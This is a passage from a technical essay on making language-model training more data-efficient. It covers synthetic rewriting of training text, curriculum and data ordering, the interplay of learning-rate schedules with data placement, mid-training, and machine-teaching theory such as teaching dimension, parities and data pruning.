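or 21%. With SmolLM2 and the 22-billion-parameter student it is under 2%. If small rewriters remain good enough, the share will keep falling as students grow. The choice of rewriter can still matter a great deal for the bill: Niklaus and colleagues made the 486 billion tokens of FinePhrase in about 14,700 hours of chip time, whereas REWIRE, an earlier corpus of 400 billion tokens, took around 352,000 hours with a 70-billion-parameter model.

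Roberts and colleagues estimate that a model trained on natural text alone with 10^22 FLOPs would need 5 times as many tokens to match the best mixture. They don't state a compute multiplier, but their fitted curves imply about 32 times as much compute, because the best model size grows with the amount of text. The curves also imply that the mixture would reach the natural-only loss with about an eleventh or a twelfth of the compute, including the compute used for rewriting.

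The two figures differ because the gap in loss stays constant while both curves flatten. As they flatten, closing that gap takes more compute, and beyond some point natural text alone would never close it. Davidson and Houlden's argument depends on this pattern, in which the upward gain is larger than the downward one. But the figure of 32 is an extrapolation beyond any run the team carried out. In another of the team's fits, the token multiplier is 12 instead of 5, with an error range from 6 to 45.

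Changing the source corpus has a much larger effect. When the team replaced FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, the estimated gain from the best mixture fell from 0.0825 to 0.0058 bits per byte, and the best share of rewrites fell to about 8%. On the fitted curve for DCLM, this gain corresponds to a compute multiplier of only about 1.2 at 10^22 FLOPs. The extrapolation is rough because the DCLM experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters. Still, it suggests that most of the factor of 32 came from filling gaps left by FineWeb-Edu's strict educational filter, many of which a broader selection of pages would also have filled.

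None of these figures includes the compute used to train the rewriter, about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOPs. Counting all of it toward a single student would cut the upward multiplier from 32 to less than 3, and in the downward case the developer would use over ten times more compute than with natural text. Developers can avoid this because SmolLM2 is public and one rewriter can serve any number of students.

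### When real text is scarce

A developer who has run out of good pages has to repeat them or rewrite them. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case, with only 200 million tokens of real text, a model with 300 million parameters and no limit on compute. Their lowest loss when training on the real text alone, after tuning the number of passes, was 3.55. Adding 32 encyclopedia-style rewrites of every page lowered it to 3.41. They estimate that reaching this loss without rewrites would take 1.48 times as much real text.

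Joining all the rewrites of a page into one long "megadoc", with the original at the end, raised the data multiplier to 1.64. Putting the original last worked better than putting it first, perhaps because reconstructing a detailed page from looser versions is a harder and more useful exercise than the reverse. The best multiplier, 1.80, came from cutting each page into pieces and having the rewriter insert a short explanation of how each piece leads to the next. Much of the advantage arose because the student could train for about five times as many steps before it began to memorise its text.

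These are data multipliers, and achieving them takes a lot of compute. Across all pages, the 32 rewrites per page total about 3.7 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote them, using more than 160 times the compute of one training pass over the real text. This only makes sense for a developer that has spare compute and no new text left to train on.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, obtained larger gains by adapting the rewriter to the student. Their system, SynPro, trains a rewriter with about a billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A rewrite scores well if it is well written, faithful to the source and useful to the student at its current stage. To estimate usefulness, the system briefly trains a copy of the student on reference tasks and measures how much better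 the copy then predicts the rewrite. Whenever the student stops improving, the system retrains the rewriter and produces a new batch of rewrites.

A student model with 400 million parameters, trained by repeating 0.8 billion real tokens, did as well as it would have on 6.6 billion fresh tokens. With SynPro and the same real tokens, it did as well as on 34 billion, or 5.2 times as many. This multiplier ranged from 3.4 to 5.2 across the main settings and reached 8.6 in one where the student had more real text. Removing the score for usefulness lowered the multiplier from 5.2 to 2.7, so choosing material to suit the learner, as a tutor does, roughly doubled the benefit of rewriting. Prompting the same rewriter without reinforcement learning gave a multiplier of 2.1.

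At 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, models trained with SynPro beat models trained on the same number of fresh tokens. The question format probably explains part of this advantage, since SynPro turns pages into questions and the reference tasks consist largely of instructions and questions. The 1.1-billion-parameter SynPro model scored 5.2 points higher than the fresh-token model on a common-sense quiz but 3.4 points lower on completing everyday scenes. However, its loss on ordinary web text was lower than with repetition, so the benefit of SynPro was not limited to answering quizzes.

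SynPro reduces the need for fresh text but uses more compute. The whole process took 221 hours of chip time for the smallest student, while training once on 34 billion fresh tokens would have taken about 115 hours, if that many had existed. For the 1.1-billion-parameter student, SynPro took about a fifth more chip time than training on fresh tokens would have.

### Models that rewrite their own training text

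Most of these rewriters were stronger than the student models or had learned from far more text. A frontier model has no such rewriter available. But a rewriter trained on the same pages as its student can still help, even though it has no information that the pages lack, because a model doesn't learn everything a page contains by reading it once or even ten times. Restating the page can make the rest easier to learn, much as a person may understand a lecture only after writing it up.

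Roberts and colleagues tested this with 5 billion tokens of real text and student models of up to 3 billion parameters. For each student, they trained a rewriter of the same size with one pass over the same text, then taught it to follow rewriting instructions using a stronger model's rewrites of only 1,000 documents. At every size, training on a mixture of real text and rewrites beat the best result from real text alone. After 24 passes over the real text, the 3-billion-parameter model finished at 1.51 bits per byte, worse than its best of 1.24 earlier in training. With the same compute and 71% rewrites, it finished at about 1.16.

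Some rewrites contained arithmetic mistakes or invented details, and one contradicted its source. The rewrites helped with mathematics and code at every budget. On factual and common-sense questions, however, the 3-billion-parameter model did better with real text alone until the budget exceeded six passes, and the smallest models did so at nearly every budget. According to the fitted law, rewrites helped the 1-billion-parameter model by reducing repetition, but did not lower the loss it would eventually reach.

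Yu and Xiong also tried a rewriter the same size as the student. They had trained it on the same real text by plain repetition, then taught it to follow instructions. The multiplier was 4.8, nearly as high as the 5.2 with an outside rewriter. The system still depended on other models to judge the writing and its faithfulness.

Self-improvement through rewriting gets more out of a fixed set of documents, but the gains do not keep compounding. SynPro stopped gaining after three rounds, and Roberts and colleagues tested only one. Rewriting also cannot supply the results of an experiment that nobody has run or a skill that no document demonstrates. For Davidson and Houlden's leading AI, rewriting would mainly postpone a shortage of text.

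## Changing the order of the training data

Reordering a corpus requires no new text or second model, and better order is part of Davidson and Houlden's quality factor. If people learn slowly partly because they encounter things in the wrong order, a model should learn faster from a well-ordered corpus than from the same corpus shuffled. This is hard to test because most schemes that change the order also change which documents the model reads.

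### Easy examples first

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced "curriculum learning" in 2009. A developer scores the training examples by difficulty, shows the network the easy ones first and gradually moves on to harder ones. The researchers hoped this would speed up learning and produce a better final model.

In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) compared easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random orders. Curricula helped mainly when training was short or when many examples had wrong labels. A short run may end before the network learns the basics. Wrongly labelled examples look like hard ones, so an easy-first order postpones them. They also found that networks learn examples in a highly consistent order anyway, so a network trained on shuffled data already follows something like a curriculum.

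Early results with language models were no better. *Do Data-based Curricula Work?* reports that curricula rarely helped BERT and T5, and that random order did as well or better. Most of the BabyLM teams that tried curricula, using about as much text as a child encounters, also found little benefit. Web-scale training might be different because a model usually trains on each document only once, so the order determines the only point at which it can learn from that document.

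### Six measures of difficulty

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models on web text. In the main experiments, each model had 500 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens. The team scored documents on six measures: compressibility, vocabulary variety, Flesch readability, number of tokens, average number of tokens per word, and how well another language model predicts the text. Scoring and sorting the whole corpus cost at most about four dollars, so the multipliers need no correction for this compute.

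The simplest curriculum sorted the corpus strictly from easy to hard. Another went through ten difficulty levels in turn, with the documents shuffled within each level. An interleaved version went through all ten levels ten times, using a tenth of the tokens each time.

Strictly sorting the training data usually gave an early lead that shrank or disappeared by the end of training. The better curricula reached the shuffled baseline's highest score in fewer steps, which gives a multiplier of 1/(1 − share of steps saved).

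| Curriculum | Measure of difficulty | Steps saved | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels, once through | Compression | 39.5% | 1.7 |
| Ten levels, once through | Variety of vocabulary | 31.7% | 1.5 |
| Ten levels, ten times through | Compression | 41.7% | 1.7 |
| Ten levels, ten times through | Number of tokens | 23.5% | 1.3 |

The paper's largest figure, a 45% saving in training steps, is for reaching 99.5% of the baseline's best score. One curriculum based on document length reached that target in 44.8% fewer steps and the full score in 29.8% fewer, so lowering the target by half a percent raised the speedup from 1.4 times to 1.8 times. The baseline's score hardly rises late in training, so a tiny difference in score corresponds to many steps. The models were also weak. On three of the eight tests, a model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens did no better than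 guessing.

It isn't clear that moving from easy to hard produced the gains. The largest saving in the table came from a curriculum that returned to easy documents ten times. The readability curriculum started badly but finished ahead of the baseline. A high Flesch score means a text is easy to read, so if the team sorted by the raw score, this curriculum ran from hard to easy.

Some of the gain came from selection. In three cases where a curriculum reached its best score before the end of training, the researchers trained a new model on only the documents read by that point, in shuffled order. The new model beat the baseline because its data left out the most extreme documents, but it did worse than the model that read the same documents in order. Another version of the ten-level curriculum drew about a quarter of its tokens from the hardest level, so it changed the content of the corpus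 as well as its order.

The most lasting gains came from training on a curriculum first and then on shuffled text. After 100 billion tokens, a model trained this way was still about 3.1 percentage points ahead. But it had switched to shuffled text at its best checkpoint, before training on the last part of the sorted corpus, so selection may have contributed here too.

### Smaller differences in larger models

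In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) kept the set of training samples fixed and trained for much longer, on 300 billion tokens. They trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, using the designs of Pythia, a family of open models for research on training. They sorted the text by the age at which people learn its words, by how common the words are, or by how varied the verbs are, and compared each order with a random one.

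Elgaar and Amiri tracked 14 statistics of the models' parameters to find out whether a curriculum changes the course of learning, and used them to divide training into phases. The same phases appeared with every data order, but the curricula changed how long a model spent in each phase and how stable its training was. With random order, models of up to 70 million parameters had noisier gradients, and models of up to 160 million developed a fault in their output layer late in training, while their loss got worse. The curricula largely prevented this. At 410 million parameters the differences had narrowed, and they do not regard the results at 1 billion as evidence of a lasting advantage.

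Direction did matter in the one small model tested with the verb-based order reversed, which lost much of the accuracy it had gained from the original order. The effects on grammar were mixed. Sorting by verbs raised accuracy on one type of question by about nine points on average, though not in the 410-million-parameter model. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points.

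Although the set of samples was fixed, the frequency-based order sorted them partly by subject as well as by difficulty, putting much of the computer code early and many of the ordinary web pages late. The study gives no multiplier, but it suggests that some curricula help by protecting small models from a problem that larger ones don't have. It is less certain that the benefit always fades with size, since Zhang and colleagues still found a 2% gain in a model with 3 billion parameters after 40 billion tokens.

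### Why the end of training can waste good data

Developers usually care more about the quality of text than its difficulty, and it seems natural to put the best text last, when the model can learn the most from it and has little time to forget it. This order conflicts with the way they normally train models.

At each step, training calculates a gradient from a batch of text and multiplies it by the learning rate, η, to set the size of the change:

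new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

In practice the optimiser also rescales the gradient, but η still controls the size of the step. Developers usually begin with a high learning rate and lower it towards the end. Each batch is a sample of language, so its gradient is partly random. Large steps make fast progress but leave the parameters scattered around their best values. Smaller steps at the end let the randomness average out.

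Lowering the learning rate to zero during training saves a lot of compute. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a 610-million-parameter model this way on 80 tokens per parameter. Its loss was lower than that of a model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with a learning rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak, which is a compute multiplier of at least 200/80 = 2.5.

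The drawback of saving the best text for the end is that each training step changes the model least then. If the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, the last tenth of training accounts for 0.1² = 1% of the sum of all the learning rates, while the first tenth accounts for 19%. These percentages exaggerate the disadvantage of coming last, because later training partly overwrites what the model learned earlier, but the best text may still have very little influence.

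Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*. With a constant learning rate, models trained on text in ascending order of quality did substantially better than models trained on text in random order. With the usual decay in learning rate, much of this advantage disappeared. They recovered it by lowering the rate only moderately, or by averaging the parameters of several copies of the model saved late in training, which reduces noise without shrinking the learning steps as much. With these changes, models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens scored 1.64% higher on benchmarks than with random order. This gain is real but modest, and it can't be converted into a multiplier without a scaling curve.

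Zhang and colleagues kept their learning rate constant, which favours curricula. A developer who gave up learning rate decay to gain a factor of 1.7 from ordering the data might lose more than that. But decay may matter less for a finished assistant. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning on example answers if their learning rate had stayed constant during pre-training.

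### The last tenth of training under two schedules

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Bilibili, shows that whether curated text helps late in training can depend on the learning rate. The report compares two learning-rate schedules, each with and without a larger share of curated text, from sources such as books, encyclopedias and academic papers, in the last 10% of training. A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve for almost the whole run. The warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule holds the rate at its peak and lowers it only at the end, here during the last 10%.

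With WSD, adding curated text produced the best result of the four, an average of 38.10 on six benchmarks. With the cosine schedule, the same addition lowered the score slightly. In an earlier test without extra curated text, the two schedules had ended with similar scores.

The difference in learning rates may explain this. The schedules the team plots end at a tenth of the peak rate. Over the last tenth of training, such a cosine schedule averages about 11% of the peak, while a rate that falls in a straight line from the peak averages 55%. Under WSD, the model therefore trained on the curated text at about five times the learning rate it had under the cosine schedule. The team suspects that a model needs time to adapt to a new mixture of text, and that the rate at the end of the cosine schedule is too low for this.

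The runs with extra curated text presumably contained more of it in total, so the gain under WSD is not purely an effect of order. But the same change slightly hurt results under the other schedule, so selection alone can't explain the gain.

### Finding the best position

If a model gradually forgets early data and reads late data at a low learning rate, the best position for good data may lie in between. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) looked for this position by measuring a finished model's loss on each training batch, in the order it read them. The resulting re-evaluation curve is lowest at the batches the model has retained best, and they proposed placing good data there.

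They tested this with ten models, each with 610 million parameters and trained on the same 50 billion tokens. One tenth of the text was rich in code, and each model trained on that text during a different tenth of the run. The learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run. The model that trained on the code just before the drop predicted new code best, as the re-evaluation curve had indicated, even though loss on new text fell quickly after the drop. This is one of the cleanest tests of order because only the position of the code changed.

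A developer can't train a large model twice just to find the best position, so the researchers also derived a formula for the curve's shape:

scaled loss at time t = 1 − √c(t) × t^m

Here t is the fraction of training completed, and c(t) is the relative weight that an update made at time t has in the final parameters. Standard training shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, which gradually erases old updates, so c(t) is low for most early updates and for any made at a very low learning rate. The factor t^m reduces the value of early text further, because an update that helped the model then may not help it later. The exponent m depends on the schedule, the number of tokens per parameter and how quickly old updates fade.

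Meta tried ending the training of its Llama 3 models with practice problems in mathematics. This greatly helped the 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, but did not help the 405-billion-parameter model. One possible reason is that the larger model's final stage lasted only about three steps (40 million tokens at 16 million tokens a batch), with a learning rate already close to zero. The larger model, being stronger, may also have had less to learn from school problems.

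The researchers then continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had already processed 900 billion tokens. Placing mathematical text halfway through the extra training worked better than placing it at the end, at all three learning rates they tried. The differences were small, as expected, since the added text made up only 0.14% of all training.

### Choosing the order and the learning rate together

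*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate a data multiplier. The researchers first trained a model with 630 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text from DCLM-Baseline, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematics. They varied when the mathematics appeared and when the learning rate fell. For each learning-rate schedule, the table gives the lowest loss on new mathematical text, both when the mathematics came in a separate stage and when it was part of a fixed mixture.

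| Learning rate during the extra training | 2.1 billion mathematics tokens | 5.2 billion | 10.0 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout | 1.611 | 1.502 | 1.419 |
| Stays constant | 1.542 | 1.472 | 1.422 |
| Starts to fall when the mathematics begins | 1.539 | 1.448 | 1.383 |
| Falls only in the last 40% of the mathematics stage | 1.516 | 1.428 | 1.369 |

When the learning rate fell throughout training, saving the mathematics for the end gave a higher loss than starting it earlier and mixing it with web text. With 2.1 billion tokens of mathematics, the loss was 1.679 for a final stage of pure mathematics and 1.611 for an earlier start with four times as much web text mixed in. With a constant learning rate, a final stage of pure mathematics was best. The lowest losses came from keeping the rate high until well into the mathematics stage, then lowering it.

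Interpolation between the columns suggests that a developer whose learning rate falls throughout training would need about 4.7 billion mathematics tokens to match the best schedule's result with 2.1 billion, a data multiplier of 2.2. At 5.2 billion tokens, the multiplier is 1.8. Compared with starting the decay when the mathematics begins, the best schedule has a multiplier of only 1.2 to 1.3. These multipliers show how much less mathematics data is needed, not how much less compute, since every run used the same total compute. They also cover only one subject, and better results in mathematics often came with a higher loss on ordinary web text.

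The paper explains the reversal with a simplified model in which training on mathematics reduces the remaining error and removes random errors left by earlier steps. At a constant learning rate, the mathematics reduces the remaining error by the same amount wherever it is placed, so it helps most at the end, where it can remove the most random errors. When the learning rate falls, mathematics placed earlier gets larger steps, which can outweigh the advantage of placing it last.

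Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, extended scaling laws to text whose quality changes during training. In their model, the error after training for time t is roughly proportional to

t^(−s) + η ∫ K(t − τ) × σ²(τ)/b(τ) dτ

where the integral runs from the start of training to time t. The first term is what the model has yet to learn, and the exponent s is smaller for harder problems. The integral adds up noise: σ²(τ) is the noise in the text read at time τ, b(τ) is the batch size, and K shrinks as that noise recedes into the past. Noise from the end of training counts most, so with a constant batch size the cleanest text belongs at the end. Clean text also allows smaller batches, which give the model more steps from the same number of tokens without adding noise.

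They therefore recommend cutting the batch size when training reaches the curated text, holding it there and then raising it again. Raising the batch size has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. They tested this method on a model with 15 billion parameters that uses 2.4 billion of them for each token. After 108 billion tokens of curated text, the model averaged 51.5 on 14 benchmarks with this method, compared with 49.8 with WSD and 48.5 with a cosine schedule. On public mathematics and code, the method beat the best alternative by 5.3 points for a model of the same design and by 3.3 points for one with 600 million parameters.

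The competing schedules used the same data, so these gains came from adapting the training settings to the text. The benefit also depended on the text's quality. In an earlier test on curated text, cutting the batch size and then raising it scored 49.1, compared with 47.7 for only raising it. On ordinary pretraining text, it did slightly worse, scoring 33.2 compared with 33.8. Small batches use the chips less efficiently, so training took 10 to 20% longer, which would slightly reduce any multiplier measured in chip time.

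### Mid-training

Many developers now save much of their best text for mid-training, a stage between the main training on web text and the training that teaches the model to act as an assistant. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and phi-4 all had such a stage, with a smaller mixture rich in mathematics, code and other selected text. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it was the last 5.7% of training, close to the best position that Bergsma and colleagues' formula predicts. Bilibili raised the share of curated text for the last 400 billion of its model's 2.8 trillion training tokens, or about 14%.

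Developers can also save the model before the late stage begins and try several data mixtures from that point without repeating the expensive first stage.

The effect of order is harder to measure, because mid-training usually adds good text as well as moving it. The added text may also resemble the tests. When Bilibili's team made instructions and answers 7% of the final mixture, the MMLU score rose from 43.8 to 51.2 and the GSM8K score from 12.8 to 28.9, but the score for completing everyday scenes fell from 63.2 to 57.8. To isolate order, a developer has to compare mid-training with spreading the same text evenly over the whole run. Bergsma and colleagues did this in their code experiment, and the best late position beat an even spread.

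### Difficulty in reinforcement learning

Order could matter more when a model practises on problems through reinforcement learning. Difficulty has a precise meaning here, since developers can measure the share p of attempts that succeed. Common methods compare several attempts at the same problem. If all of them succeed or all of them fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. With eight attempts, the chance of a mixed result is

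1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

A problem the model solves half the time has a 99% chance of being useful, compared with 8% for one it solves one time in a hundred. Postponing the harder problem until the model can solve it half the time therefore makes it about 13 times as likely to be useful. The gain in practice should be much smaller, because a random set of problems usually includes some of suitable difficulty. The phi-4 team filtered its questions for a similar reason.

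*Train Long, Think Short* (2025) tests a different kind of curriculum, which limits the length of a model's answers and gradually tightens the limit to about a third of its starting value. With the same first and last limits, tightening every 75 or 150 steps gave the highest average accuracy. Tightening every 300 steps worked slightly better on the easy problems in GSM8K, with 86.8%, but gave only 9.8% on the harder MATH500. This result shows that the sequence of demands on a model can matter, but the paper does not test whether easy problems should come before hard ones.

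### Whether better orders exist

The multipliers for ordering web text are at most about 2. They could be this small because order matters little or because nobody has found a good order. Order may matter little because a language model can learn from shuffled text far better than a student could learn from shuffled lessons. A batch often contains millions of tokens, with easy and hard passages on many subjects, so it nearly always includes something the model is ready to learn. A student takes one lesson at a time, and an hour of calculus before any algebra is mostly wasted. A model may therefore not need much of what a good syllabus does for people.

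Yet the orders that researchers have tried are crude. Sorting pages by vocabulary or compressibility doesn't put algebra before calculus, and all six of Zhang and colleagues' measures were fixed before training began. A tutor, by contrast, teaches prerequisites first and reacts to mistakes. Rewriting the training data helped roughly twice as much when Yu and Xiong's system took account of what was useful to the student model at each stage. In some theoretical cases, an ideal teacher exponentially reduces the number of examples needed.

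Luo and colleagues showed that an unsuitable learning rate can hide the benefit of a good order, so earlier failures to find a benefit don't prove that order is unimportant. But correcting the learning rate revealed a gain of only 1.64%. For models trained on mixed web text in large batches, order alone probably contributes little to a gain of 3 to 300 times. Choosing each new example according to what the learner has just got wrong offers more room for improvement, though that is selection as much as ordering.

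## How few examples an ideal teacher needs

The gains from existing corpora are only a minimum for what better data could achieve. Theorists study the upper limit by asking how few examples a learner would need if a perfect teacher chose every one. For simple problems they can calculate this number, and their results do not rule out a 300-fold gain.

### Finding a cut-off on a line

Suppose a learner must use correctly labeled points to find a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Points below the cut-off are negative and all others are positive. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of supplying the points.

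If the points are random, n of them lie about 1/n apart on average, and the cut-off could be anywhere between the highest negative point and the lowest positive one. The learner therefore needs on the order of 1,000 examples. A learner that can choose which points to ask about needs only about ten, because it can halve the remaining range each time by asking about the middle. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, a negative point just below it and a positive point just above.

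To place the cut-off to within a thousandth, a learner needs about 500 times fewer examples from the teacher than it would at random, and this ratio grows without limit as the required accuracy increases. Placing it to within a millionth would take about a million random examples or 20 questions, but still only two examples from the teacher. Most of the reduction doesn't require a teacher, though. At an accuracy of a thousandth, choosing good questions reduces the number of examples by a factor of 100, and a teacher who knows the answer reduces it by only another factor of 5.

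### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this idea into a general measure. The learner knows a set of possible rules, C, and the teacher wants to leave only the correct one standing. The teaching dimension is the number of examples this takes for the hardest rule in the set:

TD(C) = max over rules c in C of (size of the smallest set of examples that only c fits)

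The examples must teach the rule to any learner that chooses only rules consistent with them. This prevents the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code in advance, such as letting the first example stand for the rule's number in a list.

Some rules can be taught with very few examples. A spam filter might look at 1,000 yes-or-no features of a message and flag any message that contains "invoice" and "urgent" but not the recipient's name. The teacher first shows two flagged messages that agree on those three features and differ on the other 997, which proves that nothing else matters. Three unflagged messages, each with one of the three features reversed, then show that all three are necessary. Five examples are enough, and would be even if the filter looked at a million features.

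With other rules, even an ideal teacher can hardly reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose a wood contains 1,000 mushrooms, and either all are edible or exactly one is poisonous. To teach that they are all edible, the teacher has to show every mushroom, because any one left out could be the poisonous one. Goldman and Kearns proved that no set with the same number of possible rules can be harder to teach.

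Unrelated facts are hard to compress. If the labels of 1,000 items are unrelated, the learner has to see all 1,000. Much of what a language model learns consists of such facts, including birth dates and the names of small towns. Ideal material could therefore help a model learn rules and methods greatly faster, but it would do much less for factual knowledge. This fits the results for phi-4, which became much better at reasoning and worse at recalling facts.

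### Parities and easier first examples

A learner may have enough examples and still be unable to learn from them in a reasonable time. Theorists often study this with parities. The input is a string of d entries, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of those entries, so it is +1 if an even number of the k entries are −1. The learner has to work out which k positions determine the label.

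With 100 entries and 20 secret positions, there are about 5 × 10^20 possible sets of positions. A program designed for parities can find the right set from little more than 100 random examples by solving equations. A neural network instead uses gradient descent to adjust its parameters step by step. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, explain why gradient descent is slow on random strings. A guess with 19 of the 20 positions right predicts the label correctly half the time, as often as a guess with none of them right. Because the learner can't tell when it is getting closer, it may have to search through all the sets.

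Cornacchia and Mossel proposed starting with strings that are mostly +1. If μ is the average value of an entry, the covariance between the label and a single entry is

μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) for a secret position, and 0 for any other position

In random strings μ is 0, so secret positions look like the others. If each entry is +1 with probability 39/40, μ is 0.95, and for 20 secret positions the covariance is about 0.037, which is small but large enough for a network to detect.

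Cornacchia and Mossel trained a small network on such strings and then on random ones. During the first stage, it did no better than chance on random strings. Its error fell to zero soon after the switch, and it had learned the parity in 16,000 epochs. A network trained only on random strings had learned nothing after 25,000. Cornacchia and Mossel also proved that with the right curriculum, computation grows only as a fixed power of d, however many positions are secret. Without that curriculum, the exponent for gradient descent of limited precision grows with k.

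This exponential saving depends on the order of the examples and on someone supplying labelled strings whose entries are mostly +1. Anyone who can get labels for strings of their choice could solve the problem with 100 questions, by setting one entry at a time to −1 and checking whether the label is −1.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, made a fairer comparison by giving both learners the same pool of examples. A small share of these were easy strings, made up mostly of +1s, which the curriculum used first. When easy strings are rare enough, the number of training steps grows roughly in proportion to the string length d with the curriculum, and at least as fast as d² without it. The proof covers only training steps, but in experiments the curriculum also reduced the number of examples needed. The benefit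 disappeared when easy strings were common, and the curriculum did harm when they made up half the pool.

Web text probably resembles a pool with plenty of easy strings, since simple sentences are common in it. That may be one reason reordering it has given a gain of at most about a factor of 2.

Starting with easy examples can also mislead a learner. Cornacchia and Mossel describe rules that use one set of positions when a string has few +1 entries and another set when it has many. A learner that starts with one type of string finds positions that are useless for the other. They proved that any curriculum with a fixed number of stages fails on some rule of this kind.

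Later work extends these results to the Transformer. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) cites proofs that a Transformer can learn parities from a manageable number of examples if it also has to predict the intermediate products. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) gives conditions under which step-by-step curricula reduce the number of examples exponentially. Predicting intermediate products is like showing one's working in mathematics. The teacher has to know a parity's secret positions to write these products out.

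### Teaching one particular learner

The teacher in Goldman and Kearns's theory has to succeed with any learner that accepts only rules consistent with the examples. As *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out, this doesn't describe most modern learning programs, which choose a single answer by minimising an error plus a penalty. Machine teaching instead designs examples for one known learner. The teacher chooses a training set D to minimise

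distance between A(D) and θ* + η × size of D

Here θ* is what the teacher wants the learner to learn, A(D) is what the learner learns from D, and η is how much the teacher values keeping D small.

Suppose the correct rule is y = 2x, and the learner fits y = θx by minimising (y − θx)² + λθ², where the last term is a penalty that keeps θ small. With λ = 1, the true example x = 1, y = 2 gives θ = 1, because the penalty pulls the estimate towards zero. To teach this learner θ = 2 with one example at x = 1, the best choice is a false example, y = 4. A learner without the penalty would get θ = 4 from it.

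If the teacher doesn't know λ, no finite set of examples is certain to teach the rule exactly. Zhu, Singla and colleagues suggest that the teacher occasionally ask the learner for a prediction and estimate λ from the reply. Human tutors do something similar when they ask a student to explain an answer.

Tongzhou Wang and colleagues applied a similar idea to neural networks in 2018 and called it dataset distillation. They created artificial images and adjusted the pixels until a network trained on them did well on real images. They compressed the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into 10. A network trained on those 10 did nearly as well as one trained on the full set.

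The 10 images are a 6,000-fold reduction from the full dataset, but this result depended on fixing the network's starting parameters in advance. The researchers also needed the full dataset to make the images, so the method can't reduce the amount of data the first learner needs. It is harder to apply to text because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts.

Zhu, Singla and colleagues compare a training set to a coded message that the learner decodes. A tiny set that works for only one network is closer to such a message than to a good textbook, which has to work for many different readers.

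### Throwing away what the learner doesn't need

In data pruning, a less ambitious approach, the teacher ranks real examples by how much they are likely to add and keeps only the highest-ranked. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked whether pruning could reduce error with less data than the usual power law requires. Under that law, cutting an error rate from 3% to 2% may take ten times as much data.

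One analysis covers the perceptron, a very simple network that divides examples into two groups with a straight boundary. Examples near the boundary are hard and those far from it are easy. As a random sample grows, most new examples fall where the learner is already right, so the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. If the teacher can rank examples perfectly by difficulty and keeps only the hardest, taking a smaller share as the pool grows, the error falls exponentially with the number of examples kept.

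Training on the whole pool gives an error inversely proportional to its size, and training on a selection from it can't do much better. Halving the error therefore probably still requires collecting about twice as many examples, even though pruning lets the model train on only some of them.

The exponential gain also requires an almost perfect ranking. Sorscher and colleagues ranked examples with a second perceptron, whose boundary might lie at an angle to the true one. At an angle of 10 degrees, it misclassifies 10/180 of the examples, or 5.6%. Even with a ranking this good, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further benefit, which limits the data multiplier to about 4. At 20 degrees, the error rate is 11%, the threshold rises to 46%, and the multiplier is limited to about 2. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) similarly concludes that pruning by scores is generally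 unsuitable once 30% or less of the data remains.

In practice the gains were smaller still. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Sorscher and colleagues could discard about 20% of the images with little or no loss of accuracy, a data multiplier of 1.25. Most of the methods they tried for ranking images worked poorly at that scale. The best existing method measures how much harder an image is to classify when it is missing from the training set, which takes too much computation to be practical. They found a method that needs less computation and did about as well. A model that had already trained on other images needed only 10% of CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, to perform as well as it did with the full collection.

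The survey *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024) cites Marion and colleagues (2023) in support of pruning language models' training text. Filtering the web is also a form of pruning, but it can't sustain exponential gains for long, because they require a pool of available text that grows faster than the training set.

Sorscher and colleagues found that it is best to keep hard examples when data is plentiful and easy ones when it is scarce, because a learner that lacks the basics can't make use of exceptions. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) added label accuracy to the theory in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*. They compared four cases, with many or few examples and accurate or inaccurate labels. Keeping only hard examples beat using the full dataset in just one case, when examples were plentiful and the labels accurate.

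### A thousand examples of reasoning

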